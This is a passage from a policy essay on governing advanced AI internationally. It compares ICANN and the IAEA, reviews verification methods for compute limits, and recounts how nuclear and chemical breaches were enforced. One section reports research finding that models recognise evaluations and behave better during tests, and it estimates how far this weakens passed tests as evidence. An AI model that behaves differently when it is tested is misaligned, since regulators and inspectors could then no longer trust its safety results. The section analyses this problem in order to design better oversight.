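The first serious test concerned .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites. ICM Registry applied to run it in 2004, and ICANN's board agreed to negotiate a contract in 2005. The US Commerce Department then asked for a delay after receiving thousands of letters of protest, and other governments objected too. The board rejected the application in 2007. In 2010 a review panel ruled by two to one that the board had not applied its own criteria neutrally and fairly. Such rulings were not yet binding, but in 2011 the board approved .xxx without the governments' support. The process eventually worked, but approval took seven years. The dispute also confirmed other governments' complaint that the US had more influence over ICANN than they did.

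Amazon applied for the .amazon domain in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected because they wanted to protect the name of the region, and in 2013, after the United States agreed not to stand in the way, ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee unanimously advised against the application. The board refused it the following year. In 2017 a review panel found that the board should have judged for itself whether there were good public policy reasons for refusal, and told it to reconsider. ICANN gave Amazon the domain in 2019, after long talks with the eight countries of the Amazon basin had failed, and the company promised to set aside some culturally important names. Amazon had outlasted eight governments, which would have been unlikely in an organisation where each country has a vote. Countries that worry about AI's effects on their languages or elections could expect similar treatment from a body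 that only takes their advice.

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit registry that runs .org, the domain many charities use, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. ICANN had recently removed the cap on .org prices despite thousands of objections, so charities feared that the new owner would charge them more. The deal would also have turned the registry into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The registry's contract required it to get ICANN's consent before changing owners. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, including ICANN, urged it to refuse, and two weeks later, on 30 April 2020, it did. The contract gave ICANN the power to protect the public, but it's hard to know whether ICANN would have used it without pressure from an elected official. An AI body should therefore have its headquarters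 somewhere with a competent public authority to supervise it.

The last test came in February 2022. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's top-level domains, such as .ru, and shut down the root servers in the country. ICANN refused within days, saying that it had no authority to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep the internet working for everyone. Withdrawing the domains would also have made it harder for ordinary Russians to reach independent news. The refusal preserved ICANN's neutrality, which is the main reason countries that distrust each other keep using one root. This need for neutrality makes ICANN a poor precedent for a body that has to punish a country for training a dangerous model, since members would stop trusting the body's neutrality the first time it punished one of them.

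### Whether ICANN is a model for AI

In July 2024, Sam Altman called ICANN "another potential model" for governing AI, after the IAEA, because it standardises "how we navigate the digital world", according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). An exchange in early 2026 showed that people who know ICANN well are less enthusiastic.

In February, Chris McElroy, a veteran of internet policy groups, posed 21 questions in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and longtime ICANN participant, answered in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He thought ICANN had succeeded because of unusual circumstances: the US government wanted to hand over the system, trusted engineers were available to run it, fees on each domain name provided a steady income, and most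 people wanted a single internet. He wrote that nobody sane wants "one world, one AI", and that many governments see a national AI industry as protecting their language and independence. Mok thought ICANN's shared power and bottom-up decision-making, which AI lacks, were worth keeping.

Sophia Bekele, whose company fought ICANN for the right to run .africa, replied in March in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She accused Mok of presenting ICANN as a model while ignoring the people who had challenged it. Her company won its review, but a court later refused on procedural grounds to hear its evidence about staff misconduct. Another applicant, Dot Registry, won its case and $235,000 in fees, yet ICANN still denied it the domain endings it wanted. Namecheap, a registrar that contested the removal of price limits, won on transparency, but its win did not change the contracts.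 A case over .persiangulf lasted 11 years before anyone noticed that the claimant company no longer existed. Bekele wants an AI institution that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and that lets poorer countries help write the rules.

Mok answered that Bekele had misread him and that ICANN could not be a model for AI. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post of his that called ICANN a "potential model". The words match Altman's statement in Axios exactly, so Mok was probably quoting Altman. Mok and Bekele therefore agree that nobody should copy ICANN, but they disagree about participation. Mok values civil society having had a place in ICANN from the beginning, while Bekele thinks a place is worth little if winning a case changes nothing.

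Bekele was a litigant with a commercial interest, and most of her examples involve firms competing for profitable names, so they provide little evidence of how ICANN treats the wider public. But the gap between a ruling and a remedy is a serious flaw, and an AI body could narrow it by letting review panels suspend or cancel decisions. Leibovitch (2025) made a broader complaint on a mailing list for individual users, calling ICANN's multistakeholder model a "smokescreen" that lets an industry regulate itself, though he conceded that its expert committees look after the technical infrastructure well.

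Mueller makes the best case for the private form. He told Hendrix that digital systems cross borders but states are too nationalistic to govern them together. A private body can start work while governments argue. But in a comment on McElroy's article, Mark Datysgeld named the main obstacle, which is that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root. A registry that leaves ICANN loses its customers, but a developer could quit an AI standards body and go on training and selling its models. The body would have to offer companies something else they do not want to lose.

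A private body run by stakeholders may also act too slowly. Criminals register web addresses that imitate banks and abandon them within days, while ICANN's participants have argued for years about what to do. The Stimson Center reported from ICANN's meeting in October 2025 that its model struggles to act quickly enough against scam networks. Some participants wanted stronger measures, and others feared that ICANN would drift into censorship. AI changes at least as fast as online fraud, so an AI body that worked by consensus would need a faster procedure for emergencies. ICANN's emergency procedure allows two thirds of its board to impose a temporary policy for up to a year.

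### The companies' offer to the G7

On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Evian, France. They discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. OpenAI's Chris Lehane hoped shared standards would help other countries keep access to frontier models. This was pressing because the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models the week before.

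Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. It warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of inconsistent national rules and let governments appear to be doing something. It also called for standards on how companies behave, such as whether they give smaller developers fair access to computing power.

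The demand for enforcement is sound, but the precedents that Brookings cites do not support a body run by companies. One is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering and which blacklists countries that fail to comply. The other is Basel III, a set of capital rules for banks that national regulators enforce. Officials write both sets of rules, and banks only lobby and comment. The same is true of the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to that board, according to an OpenAI official quoted by Semafor. If the G7 wants standards with this kind of force, governments will have to adopt them, and companies should not have a veto.

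Brookings also wants rules on competition, and these too would make agreement harder. A country may support a common test for dangerous models and still object to foreigners deciding how its companies share their computers. National competition authorities can already deal with such sharing.

### Tasks that suit a private body

Companies will follow a private body's rules as long as membership is worth more to them than complying costs them. Suppose banks buy AI only from developers that publish test results in a shared format, and one developer earns $200 million a year from banks. If publishing costs $5 million a year, the developer will comply. If the body then told it to delay a new model, at a cost of $2 billion, the developer would do better to leave. A private body can therefore manage tasks on which companies mostly agree, but it cannot restrain a company that expects to gain a lot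 by refusing.

| Task | Why companies would take part | Suits a private body? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared formats for test results and incident reports | Their customers and tools can read everyone's data | Yes |
| Incident identifiers | Everyone can tell which reports concern the same event | Yes, but only a law can make companies report |
| Test methods | Buyers and regulators can compare models | Yes, if independent experts have the final say |
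| Deciding how much danger is acceptable | Stricter rules would cost them money | No: a political decision for governments |
| Limiting training runs | A company that ignored the limit could get ahead | No: needs inspectors and penalties |
| Ruling that a company or country has broken a limit | The accused would rather leave | No |

Shared formats are the easiest place to start. Brookings notes that companies are already standardising how AI models connect to other software and how agents communicate with each other.

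Incident identifiers would work much like internet numbers. Suppose a hospital in Spain and a bank in Japan both find that the same AI agent has deleted records without permission. If they report it under separate systems, nobody may notice the connection. A central body could give every national authority a block of numbers, as ICANN gives blocks of internet numbers to five regional registries. The Spanish authority would assign the fault a number, and the Japanese authority would use the same one. Software engineers have used a similar system for security flaws since 1999. The central body would not need to investigate incidents, so governments could join with little risk of exposing their secrets.

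Test methods need more care because developers, who know their models best, also gain from tests that their own models pass. Developers could help write the general method, while independent researchers and government safety institutes could choose the questions and keep them secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Elected governments should decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept as well as on the test scores.

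A national law can make a private standard binding by requiring companies to use it. This is often sensible, because officials rarely have time to write technical formats. But the legislature should specify a particular version. If the law requires "the current standard", a committee that includes the companies can change the country's rules without another vote in the legislature.

### How companies capture a standards body

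Capture occurs when the firms that a body oversees come to control it, and it can begin with a voting rule. Registries and registrars have only six of the 20 votes on the GNSO's council, but they can veto proposals because the council is divided into two houses. If the council voted as a single house and required a two-thirds majority, a proposal would need 14 votes, and these firms would need an outside ally to block it. An AI body should use a single house. Some developers would then refuse contracts that bound them to future rules, but their customers and governments could insist that they join.

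Attendance matters as well. A large company can pay staff to spend years in working groups, while a charity may struggle to send a volunteer to one meeting. ICANN can pay for GNSO participants' travel, but its bylaws do not require it to. An AI body should pay the expenses of people who represent the public and publish how many attendees at each meeting worked for developers. Even if the votes look balanced, the body has a serious problem if most drafts come from the same two companies.

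The standards may also become a barrier to competitors. McElroy complains that ICANN charged about $180,000 to apply for a new domain ending, too much for many of the people who had experimented with them earlier. OpenAI could easily afford a $5 million test that would ruin a new company. The body could guard against this by basing fees on revenue and asking small developers to try each test before the body adopts it.

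A private body also depends on its funders. ICANN gets most of its income from fees paid by registries and registrars, so its income grows as they sell more domain names. If the largest developers supplied most of an AI body's budget, each could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a proposed test. Long contracts with fixed payments would weaken that threat, as would capping each company's contribution at a tenth of the budget.

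The clearest warning signs would be that every sponsor's model passes every test for several years while serious incidents increase, or that people win complaints and the body changes nothing. Governments could choose and pay an auditor to check for both every year. If the auditor found that developers had blocked a necessary change to a standard, governments could write that standard themselves and leave the body to maintain the formats and numbers.

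## Inspecting and verifying

Governments that agree to limit AI training will want to know whether the others are keeping to the limit. The IAEA answers a similar question about nuclear material every year, for almost every country. Its inspectors have to establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. The agency concentrated on correctness until 1991, when Iraq showed how much a state could leave out. An AI agency could already count the chips in a data centre it knows about. Learning what those chips had computed, or finding an undeclared data centre, would be harder.

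### How IAEA safeguards work

Under IAEA safeguards, a state with a comprehensive agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, must first declare what it holds and where. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that each facility counts and measures its material and submits an itemised list with the type, quantity, form and location.

The agency then checks the accounts. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it measures only 107 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The gap could be due to theft, but it could also be due to material stuck in pipes or measurement error. A plant that processes 1,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA (2014) still describes accounting, and checking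 the accounts in the field, as the core of safeguards.

Seals and cameras keep inspectors' findings valid between visits. Once an inspector has measured and sealed a container, the next inspector can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

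When this record is interrupted, inspectors can lose track of nuclear material, as happened in Iran. Before the American and Israeli attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, or about ten significant quantities. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had not told the agency how much had survived or where it was. On returning, inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

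During routine inspections, inspectors compare a facility's records with the material itself and measure a selection of items. How often they come depends on how quickly a state could use the material in a bomb. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, but allows three months for material in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states.

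Inspectors also take samples, nearly 1,000 of them in 2025. Some are of nuclear material. Others are dust that inspectors wipe from walls and equipment, because a few particles can reveal that a plant enriched uranium further than it declared. The agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images that year, which analysts in Vienna check for unexplained construction. The analysts also use a database, updated automatically twice a day, of news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts.

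About once a year, the agency evaluates each state as a whole by comparing what the state reported, what inspectors found and what other sources show. Krawec thinks the system works because of this comparison. For instance, a company's announcement that it has exported nuclear equipment should match something in the buyer's declaration.

The agency matches the wording of its conclusions to the strength of the evidence. In its report on 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still looking for undeclared material and activities in 63 other states that had given it the same powers. It could not draw any conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

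In the five recognised nuclear powers, the IAEA reports only on selected facilities. This limits what the designers of an AI agency can learn from its record, because the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, are two of the five. Neither has let the IAEA inspect its whole nuclear programme.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the agency evaluated facilities one by one and did not check whether a state had undeclared material elsewhere. Iraq had a safeguards agreement and admitted inspectors, but it was secretly trying to build a nuclear weapon. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones the agency was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much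 wider powers. Even then, the IAEA says, the little information they had about hidden sites came from national intelligence services, which edited it before passing it on.

The agency began to review its methods that year. It gained experience in South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and asked inspectors to confirm it. North Korea added to the pressure for reform in 1992, when the agency's samples contradicted the country's declaration about plutonium. The reform programme was called 93+2 because it started in 1993 and was supposed to finish within two years, in time for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

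Strengthening inspections took four years. In March 1995 the IAEA's Board of Governors divided the proposals into measures that existing agreements allowed and measures that needed new legal authority, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The agency could start taking environmental samples at declared sites immediately. Wider access required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997.

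A state with an Additional Protocol must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines, and describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The IAEA (2025) reported that 144 states had a protocol in force by June 2025, which left 47 with only their basic agreements.

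Inspectors under an AI agreement could not wait six years for such powers, because the computing needed for a given capability falls every year. The original treaty should therefore let them look for undeclared data centres, within each democracy's legal limits on searches. It should also let them use intelligence from member states, but require them to confirm it independently, since governments may pass on only what suits them.

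### AI counterparts and their readiness

Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools for possible uses in AI and discussed three in detail. She rated a public database of news, research papers and shipping records as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gave voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating. She gave compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, mainly because no international body has the authority to demand them. A treaty could provide that authority, so the low rating is no reason to leave such lists out of a treaty.

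The table compares the main tools and their readiness in 2026.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and accounting | Register of chips and data centres | Companies keep much of the data, but no international register exists | Many chips are already in use |
| Satellite images | Satellite images and electricity records | Usable now for large sites | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
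| Routine inspections | Visits to data centres and chip factories | Usable now | A visit does not show what chips computed last month |
| Seals and cameras | Secure records from chips or attached devices | Some security features are on sale; full systems are designs or early research | Years of development remain |
| Samples | Repeating part of a training run | Research only | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
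| Samples | Tests of finished models | In use | A model may recognise the test |
| Other information | Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Depends on what people know and dare to report |

A register would give every advanced chip an identifier and record each sale, move and disposal. Belfield proposed one with random audits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, seven of which also include a register. Accounting for chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly. Chips that companies bought before the register existed would be harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million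 unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs like the earlier example, which needed 29,000 chips for 100 days.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A server at a known location could send a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects this method to be available soon, and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in.

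Satellite images can reveal large data centres by the centres' unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have a similar limit, and some factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock.

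The run in the example is therefore large enough to find today. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same capability would need fewer than 10,000 chips within six months, or in about a year at the threefold rate. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government trying to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

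Visits to data centres need no new technology. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, check that the power supply fits the declared number of chips, and return at short notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also proposes visits to chip factories and developers' offices. It separates these visits, which need the host's consent, from methods that a country can use alone, such as satellite images and customs data. Treaty drafters should concentrate on the visits, because governments will use the other methods anyway.

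Inspectors need reliable records to find out what the chips computed. Ansari describes a method proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. During training, software on the chips regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and records a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors later choose a few of the intervals between copies at random. A computer that both sides trust starts from the copy at the beginning of an interval, repeats the training up to the next copy, and checks whether the result matches that copy's fingerprint. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 290 chips for 100 days, which is manageable. But researchers have not yet made the method secure against a developer determined to cheat.

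The records could come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and has a protected area that can be used to verify the software it runs. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and the protection does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

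Devices attached to existing chips might be ready sooner. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose intercepting the data that chips exchange and measuring their power use, then comparing both with the developer's declaration. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist and nobody has tested them against a serious adversary. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and was less hopeful, because the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed.

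People are the other source of information. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower schemes nearly ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know and decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 98 per cent. With 20 people, it is 33 per cent. Smaller projects are therefore harder to discover through staff as well as by satellite. The chance also depends on how well the scheme protects and rewards people. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million in 2018. An engineer who reports a government's own project needs something more valuable than money, such as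 asylum for the whole family.

Limits on research into better training methods would be harder to check than limits on training, because the research might take only a few people and a modest number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including sting operations and automated code reviews. Few democracies would let an international agency run sting operations against their scientists, so a treaty that depended on stings would probably fail.

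### How many racks to inspect

Inspectors cannot take apart every machine, so they have to choose some at random. Suppose a country declares 100,000 racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, and has secretly tampered with the monitoring equipment on 1 per cent of them. Each rack that inspectors choose has a 99 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that 300 racks are all clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Inspectors who check 300 racks therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the country tampered with.

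If the country tampered with only 0.1 per cent of the racks, the same inspection would find a tampered rack 26 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have to check about 3,000 racks to get back to 95 per cent.

| Share of racks tampered with | Chips affected | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 26% | About 3,000 |

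In the first case, the affected chips could barely complete the forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, if the country could link them together. A year later, with methods ten times as efficient, 3,200 chips could reach the same capability. The inspectors would then need to check ten times as many racks for the same assurance. A team that checks ten racks a day would need 300 days instead of 30.

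Four inspections a year, each of 300 racks, would raise the chance of detection from 26 per cent to 70 per cent, but a 100-day run could be over before the second or third. A larger penalty can compensate for a low chance of detection, but only up to a point. To deter cheating, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain, so the penalty must be slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 95 per cent and almost four times as large if it is 26 per cent.

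These figures assume that inspectors recognise every rack the country tampered with. If they recognised only half, the 95 per cent would fall to 78 per cent. The inspectors must also make the random choice themselves and announce it too late for the operator to prepare. Even then, sampling declared racks provides no information about undeclared ones, and the agency's mistake in Iraq was to rely on checking what the country had declared.

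### Openness and security

Inspection can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the access states need to be sure a rival is complying may expose weaknesses they could exploit. They found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

Suppose one government will not trust that its rival is holding back unless inspectors can examine at least six of ten aspects of the rival's AI programme, and the rival will open only four. The two cannot reach an agreement, even if both want to hold back. Better methods could make one possible by reducing the number of aspects inspectors need to examine, or by making it safe for the rival to open more.

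The risk that inspections will expose secrets is in some respects less serious for AI than for weapons. Companies announce their largest data centres, and satellites photograph them, so an inspector who counts the chips there learns little that would help an attacker. The model and the methods behind it are much more sensitive. A thief can copy a frontier model onto a portable drive, which makes it easier to steal than a warhead. Inspections could also expose the secret work that some data centres do for armies and intelligence services.

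Managed access is inspection under conditions that protect secrets unrelated to the rule being checked. The Additional Protocol already allows a state to protect commercial secrets this way, for example by covering equipment or keeping inspectors to an agreed route, provided that the agency can still find out what it needs to know. At a data centre, the operator could turn off the screens and keep the inspectors' instruments on site afterwards, while the inspectors could choose which racks to open and could read the serial numbers.

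Inspection works well for counting chips, but much less well for checking what they were used for. An inspector can weigh a container of uranium without learning how a reactor works, but the code and data that would prove what a developer trained are often the secrets it wants to protect. The host can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. The treaty should therefore require a host that closes a room to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question, and let the inspectors report that they are not satisfied.

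In a privacy-preserving check, a machine examines secret information and reports only the result. To enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the agency needs to know only whether a model's training stayed below the limit, not how the model works. A sealed computer at the data centre could check the training records, report "below" or "above", and erase its copy.

It is hard to build a device that both sides trust. China would suspect one built by an American company of stealing secrets, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one of hiding violations. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can examine, and small groups of computers that both can guard. Each side could also pick some of the devices at random and take them apart. These measures don't guarantee security, since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors. Ansari argues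 that the devices can be breakable as long as tampering leaves a trace that inspectors can find. IAEA seals work on the same principle, but they only have to show that someone opened a container. If a device leaks a model's weights, the damage is done before anyone examines it.

### When models recognise a test

Tests of finished models could show whether an agreement is limiting the abilities governments fear, such as hacking into a power company. Inspectors would first have to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two. They would also have to consider whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

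Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. This can make passing a test much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Then 82 models pass, two of them dangerous, so a model that passes has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the 18 dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, 91 models pass, 11 of them dangerous, and the chance rises to 12 per cent.

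A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, so a failed test is still good evidence. A pass is weaker evidence, and inspectors cannot reliably measure how much weaker because they do not know how many models recognise the test without showing it. More realistic tests would help, as would letting testers train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task as well as it can, which makes an ability harder to hide.

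Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem, so disclosure is no longer the right remedy. This argument is persuasive for rules about how a model behaves, but much less so for a limit on training compute, because a power meter gives the same reading whatever the model does during a test. An agency should therefore treat a passed test as one piece of evidence and never raise a compute limit because of test results alone.

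### What an AI agency could conclude

An AI agency should copy the IAEA's habit of matching its conclusions to its evidence. In the first year of an agreement, it could probably confirm that most declared chips were at their registered locations. With satellites and intelligence, it could also say it had found no sign of undeclared sites above 10 megawatts. It could not yet use secure records to confirm what the declared chips had computed, so it would have to rely on developers' own records, interviews and visits.

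Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They expect existing and proposed methods together to be sufficient, because inspectors who cannot verify what a site is doing can have it switched off and check that it stays off. This fallback is technically sound, but they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. If a monitoring device is unreliable, a government is still unlikely to shut down a data centre that runs its hospitals' software. Shutdown is more realistic for sites that only train frontier models, so a treaty could require developers to train such models only at separate, registered sites.

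Members could begin with the register, visits and a whistleblower scheme while paying for trials of the monitoring hardware. The United States and China could each offer one ordinary commercial data centre for the trials and invite the other's engineers to try to defeat the hardware. If the engineers succeeded, the agency would learn about the flaw before any government relied on it.

Some inspections will still end without an answer, because inspectors who cannot enter a locked room cannot tell whether it contains a forbidden project, a military secret or nothing of interest. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The agency's board would then only have to establish that the host had kept the inspectors out and had offered no other way to answer their question.

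## Responding when a rule is broken

When inspectors report that a country has trained a forbidden model or refused them access, somebody has to penalize that country. The IAEA leaves most of this to the UN Security Council and individual governments. In several nuclear and chemical weapons cases, inspectors established what had happened, but governments then failed to agree on a response.

### The path to the Security Council

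Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a breach occurred, the IAEA's Statute requires it to call on the state to correct the breach immediately and to inform all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. The agency has no harsher punishment, and losing its assistance matters little to a state that can build its own plants.

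Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council when inspectors cannot verify that its nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, even without proof that the state is making a bomb. An AI treaty needs a similar rule, or a developer could escape a finding by destroying its training records.

A Security Council resolution to impose sanctions or authorise military action needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council can act quickly if none of them objects. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council imposed a trade embargo four days later.

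The Security Council veto would weaken an AI agreement more than it has weakened nuclear safeguards. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, and each could veto any resolution against itself. The Council could therefore enforce the agreement only against countries with less computing power, and only if no permanent member protected them.

### North Korea, Syria and Iran

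In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and on 1 April 1993 the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to comply, partly because China opposed sanctions. The United States then negotiated its own deal in October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

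The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the Board's first report. North Korea kept building weapons, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

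In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and found uranium particles, but Syria refused to let them return. In June 2011 the Board decided, by 17 votes to six with 11 abstentions, that Syria had broken its agreement by building an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council did nothing. Because the reactor was already in ruins, this did little immediate harm, but other governments could see that a state with powerful friends could keep inspectors out for years. Syria did not agree to give inspectors immediate access until 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

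Iran's case shows what a finding of breach can achieve and how much then depends on governments. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and UN sanctions began in December 2006. Those sanctions, along with American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks, helped produce an agreement in 2015, under which Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 per cent and accepted closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019.

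Under the 2015 agreement, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China call the step invalid, which weakens the sanctions in practice.

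On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach again, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Both countries launched further strikes on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, announced that a deal gave inspectors access, but five months later they still had not returned to the bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* on 19 November that they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

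Inspectors have missed about 17 monthly checks of Iran's highly enriched uranium. They also do not know exactly where at Isfahan an enrichment plant is located, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption confused cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Grossi replied to such arguments at the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Grossi is right about the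 law, but a government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide what it still has. An AI agency would face the same refusal if its members attacked data centres after reading its reports.

### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries' compliance with a treaty that bans these weapons completely. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to retaliate. International teams removed and destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared, a considerable success for inspectors working in a civil war.

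Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held its government responsible for later attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the extension of their mandate. In June 2018 the treaty's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks. Its first report under the new powers, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia could still veto any serious penalty.

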